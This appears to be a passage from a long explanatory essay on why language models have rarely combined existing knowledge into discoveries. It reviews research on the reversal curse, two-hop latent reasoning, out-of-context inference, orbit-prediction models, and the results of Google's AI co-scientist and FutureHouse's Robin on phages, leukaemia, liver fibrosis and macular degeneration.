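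Another test used invented records with fixed correct answers, so it needed no AI judge. On questions that required combining fields, the process raised the score from 2 to 6 out of 27, a gain too small to be statistically reliable.

In a test reported in an appendix, the researchers gave 15 problems to each of three Anthropic models and had Claude Sonnet judge whether the resulting connections were genuine and new.

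| Model, from weakest to strongest | Claude Sonnet as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

This is what Amodei's explanation predicts, since the process stayed the same and only the model got better. The gap between Haiku and Opus is unlikely to be due to chance. But if Sonnet and Opus were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 4 against 8 about a quarter of the time. The two judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No laboratory tested any of the connections, so "genuine" means only that a language model judged them convincing.

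In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on material that mixed different fields. Its score rose by 5.6 percentage points on their own test and by 14.5 on a standard set of school mathematics problems. The gain on their own test disappeared when they trained the model for twice as long, and they found no reliable gain in models about nine times larger. These tests measure how well a model answers questions, so they provide little evidence about whether it discovers anything.

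The paper also acknowledges that the model had probably read about the well-known past discoveries used to test it. Zahn and colleagues leave a test with a cutoff date, like Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's, to future work.

### What it costs to search through pairs

A collection of n papers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million papers make about 500 billion pairs. Zahn and colleagues paid about $7 to run their process five times on each of ten pairs of fields, or 14 cents a run. If a pair of papers cost the same, trying every pair would cost $70 billion, but a random sample of a million pairs would cost $140,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

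Checking the results would cost much more. Suppose that nearly all the pairs are worthless and that the critic wrongly accepts 8.9% of them, as the judge did for medieval history and galaxies. That leaves about 89,000 ideas to check. A specialist who spent an hour on each would need about 45 years of full-time work and, at $100 an hour, would charge $8.9 million, more than 60 times the cost of generating the ideas. If one pair in 100,000 led to a real discovery, there would be at most ten among the 89,000, and someone would still have to run the experiments.

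A larger sample doesn't help, because both costs grow with it. A better critic would help a lot. If it accepted only one worthless idea in a thousand, the specialist would have about 1,000 to read and could finish in six months. But a stricter critic might also reject good ideas, especially strange ones. The program could instead choose its pairs more carefully, for instance by requiring a shared intermediate term as Swanson did, but Gwern warns that the most important connections may be between things that seem unrelated.

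He guesses that daydreaming could take up to 20 times as much computing as the work users ask for, and doubts that many of them would pay for it. He suggests that AI companies might pay instead and use the resulting ideas to train smaller, cheaper models. His estimate doesn't include the specialists or the experiments.

### Discoveries that need a new framework

Wolf's explanation concerns the kinds of ideas a model can have. Slashdot reports that he calls what today's models do "manifold filling". If the known facts are pictured as points on a surface, the model fills in the spaces between them but never leaves the surface. He also complains that the field produces "overly compliant helpers" rather than revolutionaries.

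Wolf's argument applies to a rarer kind of discovery, in which someone replaces accepted knowledge, so it doesn't answer Patel. Patel asked why models had not put two known facts about a symptom together, which requires no doubt about either fact. Wolf thinks models can fill exactly this kind of gap. If he is right about their strengths, overlooked cures should have been among the first things they found.

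Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar argument in more detail. Its main claim is that better prediction within a framework does not lead to a new one. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had separate laws for electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with a few equations, which also implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space. These waves later made radio possible. The essay argues that a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly and still never have found radio.

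It also gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London when most doctors blamed bad air. Farr found that people in low-lying districts were more likely to die and thought foul vapours collected there. They actually died more often because they lived closer to the contaminated Thames. According to the essay, an AI trained on his records could have found subtler patterns and made better predictions, but it would not have found the cause, because Farr had organized his data around air quality.

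Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the invisible substance that supposedly carried light, and proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it. Albert Einstein left the ether out of his theory. At first both theories explained the known experiments about equally well, so training that penalizes only wrong predictions would not lead a system to favor Einstein's.

That is a good objection to training on prediction alone, but it is weaker against a language model, which learns from much more than one set of measurements. In 1849 John Snow published his argument that contaminated water spread cholera, so a model trained on everything in print would have had Snow's argument as well as Farr's records. Developers can also reward a model for finding simpler theories, and the essay calls for them to build AI that devises new concepts.

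Goedecke replies that people, too, are limited by what they have read, and that they get new ideas by recombining old ones. In the essay's own account, Charles Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics, which supports Goedecke's point. But recombination doesn't always lead far. The essay also describes the Automated Mathematician, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to combine simple mathematical ideas and keep the interesting results. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program. A language model starts with the concepts of every field, so it has much more to combine, but that doesn't guarantee a new framework.

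The best reply is that people also miss connections, often for a long time. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed that a similar process occurs in nature. For centuries people could see on maps that Africa and South America seem to fit together, and a few remarked on it, but Alfred Wegener did not present his theory of continental drift until 1912. Patel assumed that a person who had memorized everything would quickly notice such connections. No such person has existed, and people who did have the relevant facts often failed to notice. A few years without a discovery is therefore weak evidence about what models can do, though human failures are no evidence that models will succeed.

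There is some evidence that a model can depart from the usual approach to a problem. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro proved a result in a line of work that Erdős began in 1935. By one account, everyone who had worked on the subject since then had turned it into a question about probability, and the model's proof avoided that step. This is a new method within mathematics, which is more than filling a gap in existing knowledge but less than a new framework.

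A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site says that AI companies have solved the kind of problem where software can check an answer quickly, but have made "absolutely zero progress" where it takes a century to find out whether an idea was any good. The second claim is hard to verify yet, because if a model had proposed a framework as important as Einstein's last year, physicists might still be arguing over whether it was better than the old one.

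## What a model can join from its own memory

Patel assumed in asking the question that a system with two related facts in memory would notice what follows from them. Researchers can test this by teaching a model made-up facts, since a web page may already have joined facts about real people. Suppose one training document says that Ilse Marden married Tobias Renn, and another says that Tobias Renn was born in Larkhill. The researchers then ask where Ilse Marden's spouse was born. No text gives the answer, so a model that reliably gets such questions right must be joining the two facts.

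Most of these experiments use *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of documents. They then question the model without showing it the documents again, so it can answer only from its weights.

### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on invented statements such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given the description, the largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. When the training statements put the name first, the model was right 50% of the time in the original direction and never in reverse. Asked in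 reverse, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. A larger dataset didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name their parents 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals. Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

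The failure comes from what the model stores in training and has little to do with logic, since GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". Training on a sentence that ends with Hawthorne's name adjusts the weights so that the words about the composer lead to the name, but it never requires the model to predict those words from the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. In that model, one block of weights holds the forward facts and another would hold the reverse facts, but training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero.

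Developers can fix this by changing the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks with text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every passage once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that without such a step, even training on the whole internet is not enough, because most facts appear rarely and may occur in only one order.

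These remedies work by supplying the missing direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two of them on four reversal tests and found that a model succeeded only if training had explicitly made it predict the first item from the second. Even then, the model seemed to store two separate entries rather than one fact it could use in either direction. Reversing every sentence automatically wouldn't be safe either, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, aspirin is a painkiller, but not every painkiller is aspirin.

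### Joining two facts silently

A question about Ilse's spouse needs two lookups, or "hops", from Ilse to Tobias and from Tobias to Larkhill. A model can attempt both in the single pass through its network that produces the first word of the answer, or it can write out the intermediate step. Researchers call the first *latent reasoning* and the second *chain of thought*.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for latent reasoning about real facts, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the model reasons in two steps, it should first recall Stevie Wonder internally, and the more strongly it does so, the more its answer should resemble its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The evidence was mixed and depended heavily on the type of question.

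Questions about real facts also allow shortcuts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could correctly guess "United States" because the country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. Without writing out the intermediate answer, the best models joined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when that answer was a country, but about 5% when it was a year.

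In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing 693 couples and a birthplace for each second spouse. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 couples, the training material also included the question that needs both facts, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the task. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples, for which the training material contained only the separate facts.

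In a paper first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, four models learned the separate facts and did well on the test when they wrote out the intermediate step. All four did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

They then looked for the cause. A network of this kind processes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. If the fact about Tobias's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the fact about Ilse's marriage, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it gets to "Tobias". But chance alone should put about half the pairs in the right order, so this could not explain a score near zero. The researchers still trained Llama to store first facts in its lower layers and second facts in higher ones, and the silent answers stayed near chance. They also added a penalty that pushed the model to work out the spouse's name internally. It learned to do this for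 the couples in the training examples, but not for the others.

Their best guess is that a model represents a name differently depending on its use. It learns to produce "Tobias" as an answer when it trains on the first document, and to recognize "Tobias" in a question when it trains on the second. So what it computes just before writing the name may not work as the start of a new lookup.

A later experiment led to a less pessimistic conclusion and, eventually, the new title. The researchers invented only the first fact, for example that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, and relied on Llama's existing knowledge for the second, such as who created Python. Over 17 sets of such facts, Llama correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. It could recall the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it joined roughly a third of the pairs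 it could have joined. This rate is modest, but it shows that models can sometimes combine separately learned facts in a single pass.

Balesni and colleagues can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments. One possible reason is that Python appears in a great many sentences, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, whereas an invented spouse appears in just two facts. The amount of training may also matter. In 2025, Yao and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that they can learn to join facts silently, but that the data they need grows exponentially with the number of facts in the chain. The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between silent and written answers narrows in larger models.

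If familiarity is what helps, it helps least with new research, because a recently named enzyme, like the invented spouse, is less familiar to a model than Python is.

### Why writing the link down helps

Once a model has written "Ilse Marden's spouse is Tobias Renn", the name is in the text it reads before producing the next word. It can then look up Renn's birthplace as if someone had asked for it directly, so it answers two easy questions instead of one hard one.

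Putting both facts in the prompt also helps, because the model no longer has to retrieve either from its weights. Its attention mechanism, which lets it draw on any earlier part of the text, can use both at once. When Balesni and colleagues gave Llama the two relevant facts mixed in with facts about ten other couples, it could answer some questions without first writing out its reasoning.

It also answered some when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. This result is easier to misread, because a document that mentions Ilse and then Larkhill can teach the model to associate them directly, so that it needs only one lookup later. A model that answers such questions about real people may likewise have learned a connection that somebody had already made in writing.

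Writing out the steps does not always work, because a chain of thought can get from Ilse to Tobias only if the model can recall whom Ilse married. If the model learned of the marriage only from a sentence that put Tobias first, the reversal curse may cause the first step to fail.

### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered evidence

Models sometimes combine information from separate training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from the hints left after a developer deleted it from the corpus. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One statement might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows the location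 to about two points, and a third usually settles which one it is.

City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers also disguised São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using about 5,000 statements for each city. When asked directly what a disguised city was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that needed a further step, such as what people there eat. In a multiple-choice test where the wrong answers were foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

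In another task, researchers trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, then tested whether the models could tell which coin it was. Distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on the 80% coin should give "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin, and this comparison identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

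Training rewarded something different here than in the two-hop experiments, which would explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves the network's predictions of thousands of distances, so every statement about the city pushes the weights in the same direction. However, a model can predict both the Ilse and Tobias documents perfectly without connecting Ilse to Larkhill, so training doesn't reward that connection.

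The prompt also had the opposite effect here. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt and made it answer without written reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. Combining two sentences is much easier than estimating a location from a long list of noisy distances, and fine-tuning had used far more examples. The researchers did not test whether written reasoning would have helped, and a model that could write and run a short program might find the task easy.

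The results are limited evidence of discovery. The model only had to recognize a city it already knew under another name. With arithmetic functions, it could often state a simple rule such as "add 14" after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it was poor at combining two rules it had learned. It beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20 when adding or subtracting two functions.

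Later work extended the finding to a model's own behaviour. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that a model can describe a behaviour it learned from examples, even if the examples never describe it. But in these experiments, researchers still choose the hidden fact and write the training data around it. An ordinary corpus contains far more irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues also thought models of the time were unlikely to infer the more complicated facts that worried them.

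### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model can also find a pattern that predicts its data well but is useless for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict planetary orbits had found anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on falling objects.

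Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million weights and saw only the planets' positions at regular intervals. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Good predictions don't show how a model makes them, so the researchers used a test called an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tuned the model on a small set of new questions and looked at how it extrapolated. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A model that had learned this should treat two situations alike when these quantities are similar. Across 100 such datasets, the model often gave different answers when the quantities were similar and similar answers when they differed.

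They then asked the model to predict the force itself. Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the model still predicted the force vectors at the other points poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the program searched the answers of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time, so it could find the law when the answers reflected it.

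One objection is that a small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a model cannot work out that mass, which the formula needs, from positions alone. The researchers partly allowed for this. For the arrows, they scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. For the formulas, they revealed two correct forces from each test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its answers led to another wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

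Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A model that can't measure distance accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

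Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given the last 100 positions, their model still did not learn Newton's law, but the shape of the ellipse was readable from its internal activity, with an R² of about 0.998. When the model was given only the last two positions, the force was readable instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

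This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the second result is less surprising than it sounds. The next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. A model given only two positions must therefore compute something very close to the acceleration to predict well. In these simulations the sun's pull had a fixed strength and the planet's mass played no part, so acceleration and force were effectively the same. The researchers used their knowledge of Newton's theory to choose the two-position limit, and they also had to know which quantity to look for. The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits better, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured the Newtonian one.

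Another objection is that Newton could draw on Galileo's studies of falling bodies as well as on orbits, whereas this model's training data included no falling bodies. A language model's training data covers orbits, falling bodies and Newton himself. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, each model received 450 positions, with the correct force given at ten of them, and could reason in writing before filling in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" without saying they were forces. All three models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognize that a law they knew applied to these numbers. The test covered only five systems, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so the results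 may not predict how current models would do.

### What has to come together

A model that stores two facts does not automatically learn what follows from them. Training connects the two facts if the connection helps predict the text, as it did with the disguised cities. Otherwise, something has to bring them together when someone uses the model.

Suppose a model trained only on papers from before 1986 is asked to suggest a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome. It can recall that patients often have viscous blood and write that down. It then needs a substance that makes blood less viscous. If the papers mostly say "fish oil reduces blood viscosity", the model may not recall fish oil when it starts from the effect, even though it would recognize the answer immediately. It could instead list substances and ask what each does to blood, but this would work only if the list included fish oil. A search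 engine doesn't have this problem because it can find the sentence by searching for either the substance or the effect.

This explains part of Patel's puzzle, because a user who asked a general question in 2023 usually got an answer from the model's memory, with little written reasoning and often no search. Gwern's program of random pairs would bring facts together by brute force. An agent can be more selective, because it can use what it reads in each document to decide what to look for next. Astra, for example, could search for Chabot once it had found his name in the merchant's diary.

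## Google's AI co-scientist and the phage hypothesis

An AI agent that can search the literature will soon produce more hypotheses than anyone can check. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025) describes a Google system that addresses this problem by making hypotheses compete. A revised account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, May 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Both versions report results from Gemini 2.0, so they show what a model from around the start of 2025 could do.

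### A tournament of hypotheses

A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints or papers the system should consider. Several agents, each the same Gemini model with different instructions, then work on the goal.

1. The generation agent searches the web, reads papers and writes hypotheses. Sometimes it does this by staging a debate between imaginary experts.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It breaks the hypothesis into assumptions, checks them one at a time and looks for earlier publications of the same idea.
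3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and decides which of the two is better.
4. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.
5. The meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round.

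The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. In the standard formula, a hypothesis with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of 76%. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, with more points moving if the win was unexpected.

The Elo ratings measure only the preferences of the judge, which is a language model. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. Nobody had tested most of these hypotheses, so it is unclear whether a higher rating meant a hypothesis was more likely to be correct.

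Results were less favorable in a small blind test in which experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, a slim lead given that the average across all four systems is always 2.5.

The 2026 version adds tests of the separate agents, including one that bears on whether the system can tell new ideas from old ones. Gottweis and colleagues gave the reflection agent ideas that had already been published. It rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without a search tool and 2.38 with one. Evidently, the model could not reliably tell from memory what had already been published. Even with search, the system can miss earlier work behind a paywall because it relies on open-access papers.

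The newer version also adds drug combinations and more cell lines to the cancer experiments. But it shortens the account of the system's best-known test to a single paragraph, which states that the system produced its answer from "minimal background information". The 2025 version describes that information.

### The question about phages

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Many phages have a capsid, a protein shell containing DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail can attach only to certain bacteria, so most phages can infect only one species or some of its strains.

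Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that depend on a phage to spread. Biologists have traditionally called such elements "parasites of parasites", although *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation* argues that the relationship sometimes benefits both sides. As *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* explains, an ordinary PICI has no genes for building a phage's structure. It stays dormant until a helper phage multiplies in the cell, then takes over the helper's capsids. A capsid-forming PICI, or cf-PICI, builds its own capsids but still needs a tail.

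These elements can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and identical ones turn up in *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two species that cause serious infections. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London wanted to know how the elements got from one species to the other.

The group found that cf-PICI capsids leave the cell without tails. Outside the cell, the capsids attach to tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species, and the tail then determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. The group had this result but had not made it public when they tested Google's system. They published it in *Cell* in 2025.

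That made it a good test, and made it very unlikely that the system had found the answer online. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, but here the experiments had already been done. Penadés told the BBC that he was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said no.

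The prompt was a one-page document with a short background on phage satellites, the family of elements that includes PICIs, and two research papers. One paper described the discovery of cf-PICIs, and the other introduced a computational method for finding phage satellites in bacterial genomes. The researchers then asked why cf-PICIs, but not other PICIs or satellites, occur in so many different bacterial species, and what mechanism is responsible. The system could also search all the earlier open-access literature.

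After two days, its top suggestion was that cf-PICI capsids interact with tails from a broad range of phages. The four other topics were:

- how the elements insert themselves into the chromosomes of different species
- whether they can enter a cell without the receptors that phages normally use
- what part helper phages and the environment play
- whether they also travel by other routes, such as direct contact between bacteria

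The five hypotheses cover most of the places where a biologist might look, so ranking the right one first is more impressive than including it. Penadés told the BBC that all five made sense, and that his group was now working on one it had never thought of.

### What the group had already published

Alqurainy and colleagues, from Penadés's own group, had reported the discovery of cf-PICIs in "A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", published in *Cell Host & Microbe* in 2023. Michael Le Page pointed this out in *New Scientist* in 2025. He objected that the system had received everything it needed to find the answer.

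Penadés did not dispute this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told Le Page, and he said the system had been able to put the bits together. This makes the hypothesis undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense, and the pieces are easy to list:

1. A cf-PICI builds its own capsid and packs its DNA inside.
2. It takes its tail from a phage.
3. A tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.
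4. Identical cf-PICIs occur in different species.

The first two were in the 2023 paper, the third is textbook knowledge and the fourth was in the question. If the tail determines the host and the element borrows its tail, borrowing different tails is an obvious way to reach different hosts. The wording of the question also helped. The question was what sets cf-PICIs apart from other PICIs, and the main difference is that they make their own capsids and borrow only tails.

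Penadés's group knew all this but did not at first see that the tails could explain the spread across species. According to Le Page, they had assumed that a cf-PICI could use tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Such a phage can already infect that cell's species, so its tail would usually carry the cf-PICI only to other cells of the same species. The group dropped this assumption only after finding that the capsids also pick up tails outside cells. Le Page suggested that the AI system may have succeeded because it overlooked this apparent limitation.

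This is plausible, and it would be an advantage for any outsider, human or machine. But the system may not have identified the obstacle in this case. As summarized in the 2025 version, its suggestion covers the variety of tails but not where capsid and tail meet, the part that had misled the specialists. The step from the published evidence to the hypothesis was therefore short. It was probably shorter than Swanson's step from fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, because he had to find his second literature himself, whereas here the key paper was in the prompt. The step was also not cross-domain, since all the pieces came from phage biology and some of them from one laboratory.

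The comparison of times is also misleading. The headline of PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* compares the system's answer with a decade of human work. Much of the group's time went into experiments, which the system did not do and which were needed to show that its first suggestion was better than its fourth. Penadés made a fairer claim when he told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* similarly reports that the researchers see such systems as a way to accelerate human insight rather than replace it. Whether the hypothesis would have saved years depends on whether the group would have believed it, given what they assumed about tails.

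### Leukaemia drugs in the laboratory

In the drug experiments, nobody knew the answers in advance. The aim was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The system gave oncologists its 30 top-ranked candidates, and they chose five for testing on leukaemia cells. Three of these, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

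The usual measure is the IC50, the concentration at which a drug cuts the cells' growth or survival by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect. In the 2026 version, the melanoma drug binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM), which is a very strong effect. But in an earlier phase II trial, binimetinib on its own had done little for patients with relapsed AML and a mutation in a RAS gene.

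Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the trial and say that the system proposed a different use, in previously untreated patients. Later, however, they credit the system with finding a niche for binimetinib in frail, heavily pretreated patients, because the drug avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. That is useful, but these patients resemble the ones in whom the drug had already produced disappointing results.

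The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory or clinical evidence against AML. Experts picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. The two versions of the paper give these IC50 values for it:

| Cell line | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1 (2025) or KG-1a (2026), AML | 13 nM | 10 nM |
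| NOMO-1, AML | not given | 144 nM |
| TK6, non-AML control | not given | 180 nM |
| HL-60, AML | 817 nM | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13, AML | 517 nM | 1,750 nM |

The control line makes the result look weaker. A cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a as against the control, and Gottweis and colleagues see a possible treatment there. But it was only slightly more potent against NOMO-1 than against the control, and less potent against HL-60 and MOLM-13. The figure for MOLM-13 also more than tripled between the two versions.

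KIRA6 is an odd candidate for repurposing. Repurposing is attractive because doctors already know an approved drug's safety record, but KIRA6 is a research chemical that no regulator has approved. It also isn't very selective. In 2019 Mahameed and colleagues showed that it strongly inhibits KIT, a growth-signalling protein found on many AML cells, so the death of KG-1a cells doesn't show that the system's proposed mechanism was correct. The system's output did state that other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, and it rated the idea as only moderately new.

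The 2026 version also reports seven drug combinations. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in KG-1a cells, and only two in both. The combinations weren't compared with ones chosen by oncologists or at random, so it isn't clear how good these results are.

Preparing the prompt for the combinations took less than an hour of a clinician's time, and reviewing the output took about three hours. Testing a suggestion in a few cell lines is fairly cheap, so a system that is right a third of the time could be worth using. These AML experiments all used cells in a laboratory, though, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that such results do not guarantee an effect in patients.

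### An old idea about liver scarring

In the third project, Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked the system how epigenetic changes contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that can end in liver failure. Epigenetic changes switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of the system's 15 top hypotheses. Each involved a different epigenetic target for which drugs already existed.

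The researchers tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. They added a protein that triggers scarring and used a fluorescent label to measure the activity of the scar-forming cells. Drugs against two of the three targets significantly reduced scarring without poisoning the organoids. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a type of cancer.

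The link between cancer and liver disease that Gottweis and colleagues present as unexpected was not new. Vorinostat blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases. In 1999 Niki and colleagues reported that another drug of this type stops the liver's scar-forming cells from maturing in rat cell cultures, and in 2010 Mannaerts and colleagues found a similar effect in mice with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that also blocks these enzymes. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that there was "nothing new here" and that the drugs were well established as antifibrotic.

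The organoid experiment still adds to earlier work because it used human cells and a drug that doctors can already prescribe. It is more original than the idea behind it, which is close to a retrieval of existing knowledge.

### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described a similar system called Robin in *Nature* on the same day in May 2026. Unlike Google's system, Robin also analyses the results of the experiments it suggests and uses them to decide what to try next. People still carry out the experiments. According to a Japanese press release from Nature Asia, Robin runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

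FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed treating the disease by making these cells swallow more. One substance that worked in a first round of tests was Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Robin then suggested ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Ripasudil also worked in cells in a dish.

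FutureHouse stated in a 2025 preprint that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Critics replied that drugs of its class, Rho kinase inhibitors, were not a new idea for the disease. In 2015, for example, Zandi and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports* that Rho kinase was linked to macular degeneration and suggested blocking it. Their work mainly concerned a different mechanism and the "wet" form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Laboratories were also already using another Rho kinase inhibitor, Y-27632, to help retinal pigment epithelium cells grow.

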